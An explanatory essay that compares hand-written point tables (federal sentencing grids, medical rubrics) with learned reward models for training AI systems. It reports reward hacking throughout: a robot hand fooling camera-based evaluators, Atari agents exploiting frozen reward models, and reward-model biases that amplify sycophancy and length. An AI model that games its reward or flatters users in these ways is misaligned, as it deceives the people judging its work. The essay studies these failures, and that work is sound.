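# Hand-written point tables and learned reward models as ways of encoding desired conduct

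## Two ways to turn desired conduct into a score

A point table is a written list of items, each worth a fixed number of points, with a rule for turning the points into a result. Sentencing grids, exam marking schemes and many game scores have this form, and courts and public agencies have applied point tables to people for decades. A learned reward model scores answers without a written list. Developers train it on comparisons in which people, or other AI systems, picked the better of two answers, until it gives the higher score to the answer they would probably prefer. AI developers train language models against both kinds of score, so they have to choose between criteria they can write down and preferences they can only collect by example.

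Take one task. A parent tells an AI assistant that their child has had pain in the left ear for three days and a fever of 101.3°F every evening. The symptoms come from a case in *Health-SCORE* (2026), a paper on training medical language models with written criteria. An invented ten-line table for the reply might look like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a clinician examine the child | 4 |
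| Names warning signs that call for urgent care | 4 |
| Asks how old the child is | 2 |
| Suggests a suitable painkiller, dosed for age or weight | 2 |
| Warns against aspirin | 2 |
| Avoids presenting a diagnosis as certain | 2 |
| Recommends fluids and rest | 1 |
| Warns against putting anything in the ear before an examination | 1 |
| Says when to go back if the pain has not eased | 1 |
| Uses words a worried parent can follow | 1 |

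AI researchers call a table like this, written for one prompt or task, a rubric. A grader, either a person or another AI model, reads the reply and decides whether it meets each item. *MEDIC* (2024) reproduces the grading instructions for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Under these instructions, the grader looks at the conversation and a single item, then returns true or false with an explanation. An aggregation rule then combines these verdicts into one score. The usual rule, worked through in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), adds up the points earned and divides by the maximum, so 5 points out of 10 give 0.5.

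Suppose reply A meets every item except the warning signs, earning 16 of 20 points, or 0.8. Reply B names the warning signs but leaves out aspirin, the advice about the ear and the time to go back. It also earns 0.8, though most doctors would presumably rather the parent read B. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that when points are summed, quite different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward.

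A learned reward model takes in the parent's message and a reply and returns one number, perhaps 0.7 for A and 1.9 for B. It is trained on many comparisons of other replies to other people. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) uses helpfulness as an example. Annotators rank answers by how helpful they find them, and the model learns to imitate the ranking, although nobody defines the word. In this case the model scores B higher, which looks right, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether it did so because of the warning signs or because B sounds warmer or is longer.

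### Training against a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. Researchers call the system the policy because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer. In each round of training, the policy writes several answers, a scoring function gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In symbols, training looks for a policy π that maximizes the average of r(x, y), where x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from π, and r is the reward, the only part of the formula that encodes what the designers want.

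*Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for grading with written items, describes a small training run. The researchers took 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no items selected by experts, and trained a small open model on 80% of them using scores from an AI grader. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts, or 256 answers per step and 6,400 by step 25. The mean training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. On the 81 held-out prompts, the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30, and the answers became a third shorter.

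Those figures show only that the score went up. The answers may not have improved, because any such score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want. Nay (2023) argues in *Law Informs Code* that a reward function can only ever be a proxy, since nobody can assign a value to every action in every possible situation. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy while moving away from what it was meant to measure. In one of Nay's examples, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, using rewards from human evaluators who watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. The proxy was human judgement from one camera angle rather than a written list, so a score learned from people can fail in the same way as a badly drafted table.

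Nay also quotes an explanation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The ear-pain table constrains ten variables, but it has no line for the length of the reply, whether the reply frightens the parent, or whether another claim in it is false. A policy that gains even slightly from getting one of these wrong will drift towards that error, and the score will not reflect it.

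### Gameable, auditable, amendable

A score is *gameable* to the extent that someone can raise it without the conduct it should reward. To measure this, one can compare the score with the ratings of independent judges who don't know how the score works, such as paediatricians for the ear-pain replies, before and after a fixed amount of effort, such as a set number of training steps. If training raises the table score from 0.6 to 0.9 while the doctors' ratings, put on the same scale, rise from 0.6 to 0.7, then two thirds of the gain came without better conduct. If the ratings start to fall while the score still rises, training has reached overoptimisation. *Autorubric* makes a partial check of this kind by having a second AI model regrade the answers. That can expose quirks of the first grader, but a second grader working from the same list will also miss whatever the list leaves out.

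*Auditable* means that outsiders can find out what a score rewards and contest a result. To test whether they can find out what it rewards, an experimenter could give them everything the operator makes available, show them pairs of replies, and count how often they correctly predict which one scores higher. Guessing would be right half the time. To test whether they can contest a result, the experimenter could plant mistakes in some results and record what share the outsiders find, how long they take, and whether they can name the faulty step.

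A score is *amendable* if its owners can change it precisely and with little labour, new data or delay. Suppose the paediatricians decide that a reply that omits warning signs should never outscore one that includes them. The precision of their amendment depends on what share of the targeted replies now score as intended and how many other replies' scores changed unintentionally. The second part is easy to forget, and an amendment can do badly on it even if it needs little labour, data or time.

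These properties can conflict. Publishing a point table helps auditors, but it also helps anyone who wants to earn points without behaving as desired.

### Rules, standards and decided cases

Lawyers call a version of this choice rules versus standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act ("drive no faster than 55 miles an hour") but leave the content of a standard open until someone judges a case ("drive at a reasonable speed"). Rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people working out what they may do and for the officials who later judge them. So a rule that costs F more to write and saves s per use becomes cheaper overall after F/s uses. Kaplow treats detail as a separate matter from timing. A rule can be short and a standard can be elaborate, so the length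 of a point table does not determine whether it is a rule or a standard.

Most point tables mix rules and standards. Covey (2016), in *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law*, describes rules as having empirical triggers and standards as having evaluative ones. "Warns against aspirin" is a rule, while "Uses words a worried parent can follow" is a standard, and the grader decides what it means when reading the reply. Even rules leave room for interpretation. Nay reports an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits, and the programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued on the same driving data. Covey goes further and argues that rules and standards converge in practice, through interpretation, exceptions, precedent and officials' choices about when to enforce.

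A learned reward model fits neither category well. It resembles a rule in that its score for any possible reply is fixed once training ends. But it also works more like a standard for people trying to learn what it rewards, because they can only find out by submitting a reply and seeing the score.

The comparisons used to train a reward model resemble a body of decided cases. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) explains how cases give content to law using the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban clearly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, ambulances or a military truck meant as a memorial is an open question. Each decision on one of these narrows what the next court can plausibly hold. Annotators' judgments that one answer is better than another accumulate in a similar way. But Caputo notes that judges also give reasons, which guide later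 decisions. An annotator's choice records both answers in full and which one was preferred, but not which feature of the answers decided it.

Before Congress moved US federal sentencing towards written guidelines in 1984, judges chose sentences within very wide limits. Covey recounts that Marvin Frankel, the judge who led the call for reform, complained that judges had no duty to explain their choices and that similar offenders received widely different sentences. Part of this complaint doesn't apply to a reward model, because it gives the same reply the same score every time, but its scores still come without an explanation.

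Two things complicate the analogy. Annotators often work from written instructions, which serve as a kind of statute, even if the reward model learns only from the verdicts. Leaving out the reasons can also help. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* sets out the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that people who disagree about principles can often still agree on what to do in a particular case. Collecting only verdicts can capture that agreement, whereas the drafters of a table have to argue over each line and its points.

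Caputo and Nay both apply legal theory to the design of AI systems. Caputo compares models with judges and examines Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of replacing human annotators with an AI model that works from written principles. The public can read and debate written principles more easily than thousands of annotators' choices, but the principles leave the meaning of words such as "just" to the model. Caputo proposes pairing each principle with decided examples, an idea that still needs experiments. Nay would have models learn legal standards, such as the duty of a trustee or adviser to act in a client's interest, from the record of how courts have applied them. Nay also argues that AI reverses Kaplow's costs, because a standard is expensive to instil in a model through training and cheap to use afterwards. That seems right about the cost of running the model, but it assumes that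 the model has learned the standard and not something that only resembled it in the training cases.

Both lines of work now belong to a field that Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) call "legal alignment" in their survey, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They present law as a minimum standard of conduct, to be used alongside other methods. The field is young, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the ambiguity of written rules for AI systems as a largely unexplored problem. Some of the field's stronger claims are more argument than finding. For example, Caputo writes that training on human feedback is impossible to really understand because it lacks clear principles. But unlike a lawyer dealing with a judge, investigators with access to a reward model can test it on as many cases as they like.

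### People under a table, policies in training

Evidence on how these scores work in practice comes partly from legal institutions and partly from machine learning, which differ in who or what is scored. A defendant or an applicant can read the point table. They have their own motives and often a lawyer, who can dispute whether an item applies or bargain over which facts go on the record. They also get few attempts, usually one, and failing can have serious consequences for them.

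A policy in training usually sees only the scores, never the table. The main benefit Kaplow finds in rules is that people can easily look up what the law expects of them, and here the graders and auditors get that benefit but the policy doesn't. The policy can make a very large number of attempts, with almost no consequence for a bad one, while an algorithm pushes it towards whatever scored well. Nay suggests treating an AI system as free of the strategic motives that lead parties to a contract to hide information or to calculate whether a breach would pay. Even if that holds, it offers little protection here, because with enough trials the robot hand could produce something that looked like a grasp without any intention to deceive.

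Neither record can replace the other. A table that has held up in court for decades has been tested by lawyers, but never against thousands of blind variations on the same case in an afternoon. Training runs provide that test, and researchers can repeat them while measuring quality independently, which a court cannot do with its defendants. Training runs show much less about appeals, published reasons and amendments under political pressure, where legal institutions have longer experience.

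## How a point table produces a score

Every point table works in four steps. Its authors list the items, a grader decides which of them a case meets, an aggregation rule turns those verdicts into a number, and someone looks the number up or uses it. Federal sentencing in the United States is a good example because all four steps are public and the last one uses a printed grid.

### A fraud case on the federal grid

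The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency in the judicial branch with seven voting members, writes the federal table (*Annotated 2025 Chapter 1*, 2025). Its manual assigns each type of offence a base offence level, which courts then raise or lower for features of the particular offence. The Commission's *Chapter Two Offense Conduct* (2025) refers to later chapters for adjustments that apply across offences, such as those based on who the victim was, the defendant's role, and whether the defendant obstructed the investigation.

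According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), the chapter on offences alone had 298 offence-specific items, and the Commission deleted 26 of them because no court had applied them in five years.

Take an invented defendant, the finance director of a building firm, who pleads guilty to wire fraud after using false invoices to take exactly $2,000,000 from her employer. She has one earlier conviction, for theft, and spent a few weeks in jail for it. Suppose the judge finds that no other items apply. Her offence level comes out like this:

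| Item | Levels |
|---|---|
| Base level for a fraud with a maximum sentence of 20 years or more | 7 |
| Loss above $750,000 but not above $2,000,000 | +14 |
| Abuse of a position of trust | +2 |
| Acceptance of responsibility, including an early guilty plea | −3 |
| Total offence level | 20 |

The base level of 7 already appeared in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2005 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2005), but the loss figures are new and have an effective date of November 1, 2026. According to the Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026), amendments take effect automatically on the date the Commission chooses unless Congress acts to stop them.

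Criminal history is scored separately. A past prison sentence of more than thirteen months adds 3 points, one of at least sixty days adds 2, and a shorter one adds 1. The finance director has 1 point, which puts her in Category I, the lowest of six. Category VI, the highest, starts at 13 points.

The judge then turns to the grid, which has 43 rows for offence levels and six columns for history categories. Each cell contains a range in months, which is 33 to 41 for level 20 and Category I. The grid also has four zones that determine which kinds of sentence the guidelines recommend. In the most lenient zone a judge can choose probation, but this cell lies in the strictest zone, where prison is the only option.

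If the loss is one dollar higher, it is "more than $2,000,000", so the increase is 16 levels instead of 14, the total is 22, and the range is 41 to 51 months. The extra dollar adds eight months to the bottom of the range and ten to the top, whereas raising the loss from $750,001 to $2,000,000 adds nothing. The two ranges meet at 41 months, so a judge could still give both defendants the same sentence. Even so, lawyers have good reason to dispute individual invoices. Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* notes that loss is usually the most consequential figure for white-collar offenders.

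The criminal history count has a less visible threshold. The finance director's single point leaves her in the same column as someone with no record, but a defendant with no points who meets some further conditions gets another two levels off. At level 18 her range would be 27 to 33 months, so a few weeks in jail years ago can add six months to the bottom of her range and eight to the top.

Most of this arithmetic is addition, but in the loss table only the highest matching line counts. When a defendant has several convictions, the rule depends on the crime. Under the version the Commission wrote in 2026, a court pools the losses from separate frauds, so two $1.2 million frauds count as one $2.4 million fraud. For robberies, the court starts with the most serious one and adds 2 levels if there are two, 3 if there are three, 4 if there are four or five, and 5 if there are six or more. A seventh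 robbery therefore doesn't raise the level, but another fraud can if it pushes the pooled loss over a threshold.

### Mandatory and advisory tables

Until 2005, federal judges generally had to choose a sentence from within the range, unless the case qualified for an exception called a departure. In *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that this violated the Sixth Amendment right to trial by jury. Without any finding about loss or trust, the finance director's fraud conviction would lead to level 7, with a range of 0 to 6 months. A judge could add every level above that by finding facts at sentencing, on a lower standard of proof than a jury uses. If the table is binding, those findings raise the maximum lawful sentence, and the Constitution requires a jury to find such facts unless the defendant admits them.

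The Court struck out the provisions that made the table binding and left the table in place, though it could have sent every disputed item to a jury instead. Judges still have to find the facts and do the sum, but they now decide whether the result suits the case rather than having to stay within it. By statute the sentence must be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for the purposes Congress set. The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* (2025) describes the guidelines as the courts' starting point since *Booker*. Departures remained a separate step for another twenty years, until the Commission removed them in November 2025. Judges now calculate the range and then weigh everything else together.

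*United States v. Moon Seals* (2026), a ruling by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, involves a defendant who reached the same cell of the sentencing table as the finance director by a different calculation. Malachi Moon Seals pleaded guilty to twelve counts arising from threats against members of Congress and their families. His offence level was 20 and his criminal history Category I, giving a range of 33 to 41 months, which ruled out probation under the guidelines. The prosecution, the probation office and the defence all asked for probation anyway, and the judge agreed "with severe hesitation". Within days Moon Seals threatened a former federal official, and the court revoked the probation. The case shows how far a sentence can be from the advisory result, though a single case can't settle whether judges or ranges predict better.

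Judges still have to calculate the range correctly. In the case behind the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Hess* (2026), a trial judge had added two levels because the offence involved a large number of vulnerable victims, without making specific findings about who was vulnerable. The appeals court sent the case back in 2024. The judge held a new hearing, identified 21 vulnerable victims, added the same two levels and imposed the same sentences of 240 and 180 months. The appeals court upheld them in October 2026. A defendant under an advisory table can challenge the calculation and the judge's final choice separately, but a successful challenge to the calculation doesn't guarantee a shorter sentence.

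When a table is advisory, a judge can also take account of a planned change before it takes effect. A loss of exactly $2,000,000 added 16 levels under the old loss thresholds and was due to add 14 under the new ones. Law360's *Why Wait?* reported that some white-collar defence lawyers were already persuading courts to give their clients the benefit of the coming revisions. Judges would have had much less room to do that if the old table had been binding.

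### The same steps in a rubric

The medical test HealthBench has the same parts as the sentencing manual, but each of its 5,000 conversations has its own table. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote 48,562 distinct items. Each item carries between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five categories, such as accuracy or communication. Items with negative points describe mistakes and lower the points a reply earns. The maximum includes only the items with positive points.

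HealthBench is a test, but the same kind of table can also supply a training reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had AI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt the model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 items, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

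r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of item j and cⱼ is the grader's verdict on it, 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. Both sums run over all the items in the rubric. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall.

The same formula can score the two ear-pain replies: A, which lacks only the warning signs, and B, which has them but lacks the items on aspirin, the ear and when to go back. With one plausible set of labels, the sums are:

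| Label and weight | Items | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential, 1.0 | Clinician's examination; warning signs | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Important, 0.7 | Child's age; suitable painkiller; no aspirin | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Pitfall, 0.9 | Avoids a certain diagnosis | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Optional, 0.3 | Fluids and rest; nothing in the ear; when to go back; plain words | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Total, out of 6.2 | | 5.2 | 4.9 |

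With the new weights, reply A, the one without the warning signs, gets 5.2/6.2, or 0.84, and reply B gets 4.9/6.2, or 0.79. The two tied at 0.80 with the original points.

The two designs treat mistakes differently. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, so an answer earns points for avoiding an error. A blank reply contains no overconfident diagnosis, so it would earn 0.9 out of 6.2, or about 0.15. If "presents a diagnosis as certain" were instead an item with negative points, as in HealthBench, the blank reply would get 0. A rubric with many positively phrased pitfalls therefore rewards blank replies, though this matters little when the policy already writes full answers.

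Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts with different numbers of items, but each new item then reduces the share of the others. In the original ear-pain table, a 4-point item is worth a fifth of the reward. If the paediatricians added another 20 points of useful but minor advice, the same 4-point item would be worth a tenth. The sentencing table adds levels without dividing, so a new item doesn't change the value of the existing ones.

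The smallest rubric has one item with a weight of 1. Gunjal and colleagues point out that developers already train models on mathematics this way, using a program to check whether the final answer matches the correct one.

In the last step of these training runs, the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for the sixteen answers the policy wrote to the same prompt. This step has no grid and no threshold like the one at $2,000,000, so any difference in score can affect training. An item that all sixteen answers meet, or that none meets, does not affect the comparison because it changes every score by the same amount. Only the items on which the answers differ affect training in a given round, however small their weights.

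Gunjal and colleagues also tried leaving the aggregation to the grader, which read the whole rubric, including the labels, and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This version trained the better models overall, but nobody can recompute the mark from verdicts on the items, so it is no longer strictly a point table. The grader is like a judge after *Booker*, who has a list to consider but is free to decide the result. The judge, however, has to do the sum first, and an appeals court can check it.

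### Where the points come from

The first sentencing commissioners based their point table largely on past practice. They used about 10,000 presentence reports, the files that probation officers prepare for judges, to see which features of a crime had affected sentences. Judges would recognise the basis for the numbers. Averaging past sentences could also smooth out the inconsistency between judges that had prompted the reform, but it can't remove a bias that most of the judges shared.

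The Commission used a similar method in 2026 for the robbery rule, basing the added levels on the average increase that courts had applied under the older, more complicated rules. Other numbers come from Congress. When a 2025 law set penalties for a group of drugs related to fentanyl, the Commission adopted the law's weight thresholds, noting that courts had mostly been sentencing these cases that way already.

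Some of the numbers come from rounding. Until the 2026 revision, a fraud added 8 levels once the loss passed $95,000. Prices had risen by 36% since the last adjustment, which would have put the threshold at about $129,000. But the U.S. Sentencing Commission rounded figures of this size to the nearest $50,000, using rules adapted from a 1990 law on civil penalties, and set the threshold at $150,000. A defendant who caused a loss of $140,000 therefore gets two levels fewer than under a threshold adjusted only for inflation. The Commission's *Public Data Briefing Video Transcript* (2026) estimated that the inflation adjustment as a whole would have lowered the score by two levels for 37% of those sentenced under the fraud guideline in fiscal year 2024.

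Rubric weights have a shorter history. In HealthBench, the physicians who wrote the items used their judgement to set the points. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, an AI model chose each item's label and the researchers chose the number for each label. They say that such weights can be hard to tune and suggest learning them as future work. On a HealthBench test, policies trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9%, against 34.8% for those trained with physicians' rubrics, but the score fell to 32.0% when the AI wrote its rubrics without reference answers.

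A developer can also tell an AI model to weight every item from 1 to 3. This is quick, but the choice of scale settles some questions before the model has read a single item. Reply B scores higher than reply A only if the warning signs weigh more than the three items B leaves out put together. With whole numbers from 1 to 3, the warning signs can weigh 3 at most, and the three missing items weigh at least 1 each. B can tie with A but can never beat it, whatever weights the model picks. Here are the two replies under four sets of weights:

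| Weights | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Original points, from 1 to 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Whole numbers from 1 to 3, with the 4s cut to 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gunjal and colleagues' label weights | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Equal weights | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Equal weights do worst here, but there is a well-known argument for them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared several ways of combining the same facts about people to predict an outcome, such as graduate students' grades or whether a psychiatric patient was psychotic or neurotic. He compared methods including asking judges for their overall impression, fitting weights to past cases by regression, and putting the facts on a common scale and adding them with equal weights, with each fact set to raise or lower the prediction as appropriate. Equal weights predicted better than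 the judges, and on new cases they sometimes matched or beat the fitted weights. Dawes concluded that the difficult part is choosing what to include and knowing whether each item should raise or lower the prediction. People do that well, but they are bad at combining the items in their heads.

This is partly because, mathematically, when items tend to go together, sums with different positive weights rise and fall together too. Suppose that across a large set of replies to the parent, each of the ten items is met equally often. If the items were unrelated, scores from the original points and scores from equal weights would have a correlation of 0.88. If every pair of items had a correlation of just 0.3, the figure would be 0.97. Unlike equal weights, fitted weights also pick up accidents of the sample used to fit them, especially when it is small.

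Later work has mostly supported Dawes. In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions* (2004), Jason Dana and Dawes ran large comparisons of weighting methods on real and synthetic data. Equal weights did better when the items predicted the outcome poorly. Regression weights tended to do better only when the items predicted it well by the standards of social science, and then only modestly.

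How far Dawes's results apply to a point table depends on what the table is for. Dawes could check predictions against an outcome. A sentencing table has no such outcome, because no measurement can establish how many months a $2,000,000 fraud deserves. Researchers can measure how accurately its weights reproduce past sentences, but whether those sentences were right is a moral and political question. For medical replies, researchers could ask doctors to rate whole replies and see which weights best predict the ratings.

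Even with that check, a high correlation across thousands of replies is weak evidence about the pairs that matter most. A and B are both fairly good replies, yet they differ on four items out of ten, including the one that could bring a seriously ill child to hospital. Training compares answers like these all the time, because all sixteen come from the same policy and answer the same prompt. A policy in training also changes in response to the weights, unlike Dawes's students and patients. It can learn to meet the easy items without the harder ones that used to accompany them, which weakens the correlations that made equal weights safe.

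*Rubrics as Rewards* includes one run with equal weights, but that run also used a single generic list of items for every prompt, such as "response is concise". It did worse than the runs with tailored rubrics, and Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the generic items, which miss what a particular prompt requires. Because the items and the weights changed together, the run doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. A fair test would keep the tailored items and make only the weights equal.

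## How a learned reward model produces a score, and how training breaks it

A learned reward model is produced by an algorithm that searches for a scoring function that would have made the annotators' choices likely. Nobody chooses the items or weights, so what goes into the score depends on the function the algorithm finds.

### From choices to numbers

Most developers connect choices and scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, call it the most popular option. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

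P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The two ear-pain replies scored 0.7 and 1.9, so about 77% of annotators should prefer the one with the warning signs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

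The reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between two replies' scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2.0 and 1.0, so a score of 1.9 can't be interpreted by itself. On the ear-pain table, however, a score of 16 shows that a reply earned most of the 20 available points.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs one number. They then train it on pairs of answers to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly its scores fit people's choices:

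loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. Each comparison pushes the gap between the scores in favour of the chosen answer, and the push is stronger when the scores made that choice less likely. Here the push is 0.27 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer and 0.73 if not. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers, A and B, and 73 of them choose A. The gap settles when A scores 1.0 higher than B, because 73 pushes of 0.27 towards A then balance 27 pushes of 0.73 towards B.

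In practice, almost no pair gets 100 annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward models with a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots using the same formula. The leaderboard had 130 chatbots and 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 on average. An answer in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate each answer's score separately. The model therefore has to predict scores from features of the text. This lets it score replies it has never seen, but because nobody picks the features, it can also use criteria nobody intended.

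According to Sun and colleagues, the formula assumes that each answer has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the differences between these biases follow a particular bell-shaped curve. A split of 73 to 27 therefore leads to the same scores whether the 27 were careless or had good reasons to prefer the other answer. Christiano and colleagues made some allowance for carelessness by assuming that annotators choose at random 10% of the time, so their model never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence.

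The starting model matters too, so two teams with identical comparisons could end up with noticeably different scores. Ahrabian and colleagues used the same data to train reward models from 40 chat models. Replacing the usual starting model with the best one of similar size improved results on a standard test by 3% to 14%.

### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A reward model learns some of the things its developers hoped it would. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learned Atari games from people's comparisons. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that can run out of air, the agents learned to value oxygen without access to the game's score. For the ear-pain replies, comparisons might teach a model to favour an answer that addresses the parent's real worry, a quality that would be hard to write as a yes-or-no item.

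A reward model picks up unwanted features in the same way. Suppose annotators prefer informative answers, and informative answers are usually longer. A model that gives credit for length will then predict most of their choices correctly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use length to explain how a reward model can go wrong. In other experiments at OpenAI, they had also seen optimised policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

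Test results in Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, suggest that a reward model can do well on ordinary comparisons while relying heavily on style. RewardBench is a general test of whether a model picks the better of two answers. RM-Bench varies the style of the answers as well, and in its hard pairs the correct answer has the plainer style. These are the percentages of pairs that five single-score reward models judged correctly:

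| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM-RM-70B | 88.8 | 48.3 | 54.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 82.6 | 50.7 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 82.2 | 49.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 89.0 | 46.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 91.8 | 44.8 |

Random guessing would score 50%. Among the five models, those with higher RewardBench scores did worse on the hard pairs, where style and correctness conflicted. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer choosing by RewardBench score alone would have picked the model that did worst on these pairs.

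A reward model can also learn from comparisons to favour flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's comparison data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training against the resulting reward models sometimes led language models to agree with the user rather than answer truthfully.

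Training a policy against a reward model can greatly amplify a slight preference among annotators. Suppose annotators choose the flattering version of an otherwise identical answer 55% of the time, which gives it a score about 0.2 higher. In an idealised form of training, the policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(s·r) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the answer's score and s is the strength of the optimisation. A policy that initially flattered half the time would then flatter 73% of the time at s = 5, 88% at s = 10 and 98% at s = 20. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how bias passes from the comparisons to the reward and then to the policy. Earlier work had often left it unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or both caused the increase in sycophancy.

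Some learned features are stranger. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for such biases by rewriting answers to change one feature, such as jargon or vagueness. This method finds only the features that researchers think to test.

### Backflips and Atari games

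Researchers had trained systems on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, but mostly for simpler tasks. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the method cheap enough for deep reinforcement learning. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds, spending three to five seconds on each pair. Meanwhile, the policy trained against the current reward model and produced new clips to compare. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and computing cost about $25.

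The best-known result is a backflip. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do one with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. They also spent two hours writing a reward for the same task by hand:

reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

The formula also produced a backflip, but OpenAI found that backflip much less elegant. The formula has no term for landing upright or for how the flip looks. But anyone can read the formula and change the 0.3, which isn't possible with 900 choices between clips. The researchers who called the formula's backflip less elegant were comparing it with one trained on their own preferences.

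Christiano and colleagues made firmer measurements on tasks that already had a written reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to check the results. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the written reward. They also had a program make the comparisons, always choosing the clip with the higher written reward. With 1,400 of these comparisons, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the written one. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to reward.

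In the driving game Enduro, the written score rewards passing other cars, but an agent that explores at random rarely passes one, so it has little to learn from. Human annotators rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their feedback beat one that the same algorithm had trained on the written score. Human comparisons also did better than the program's with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the contractors were instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright. That gain came partly from a written criterion, although people applied it by eye. But in Breakout and Space Invaders, even agents trained on the program's error-free comparisons never matched those trained on the written score, and in Q\*bert the agent trained on human feedback couldn't beat the first level.

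The robot hand that hovered between the camera and the ball came from the same project. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth, and did not change the learning method.

The timing of the comparisons also matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, some agents behaved bizarrely. One Pong player learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on and on. Early clips show an untrained agent, so a reward model trained only on them has little basis for scoring the more skilled play that comes later.

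In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly. They froze the reward models from their most successful runs on nine Atari games and trained new agents against them from scratch. No agent did significantly better than in the original runs, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse because they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed.

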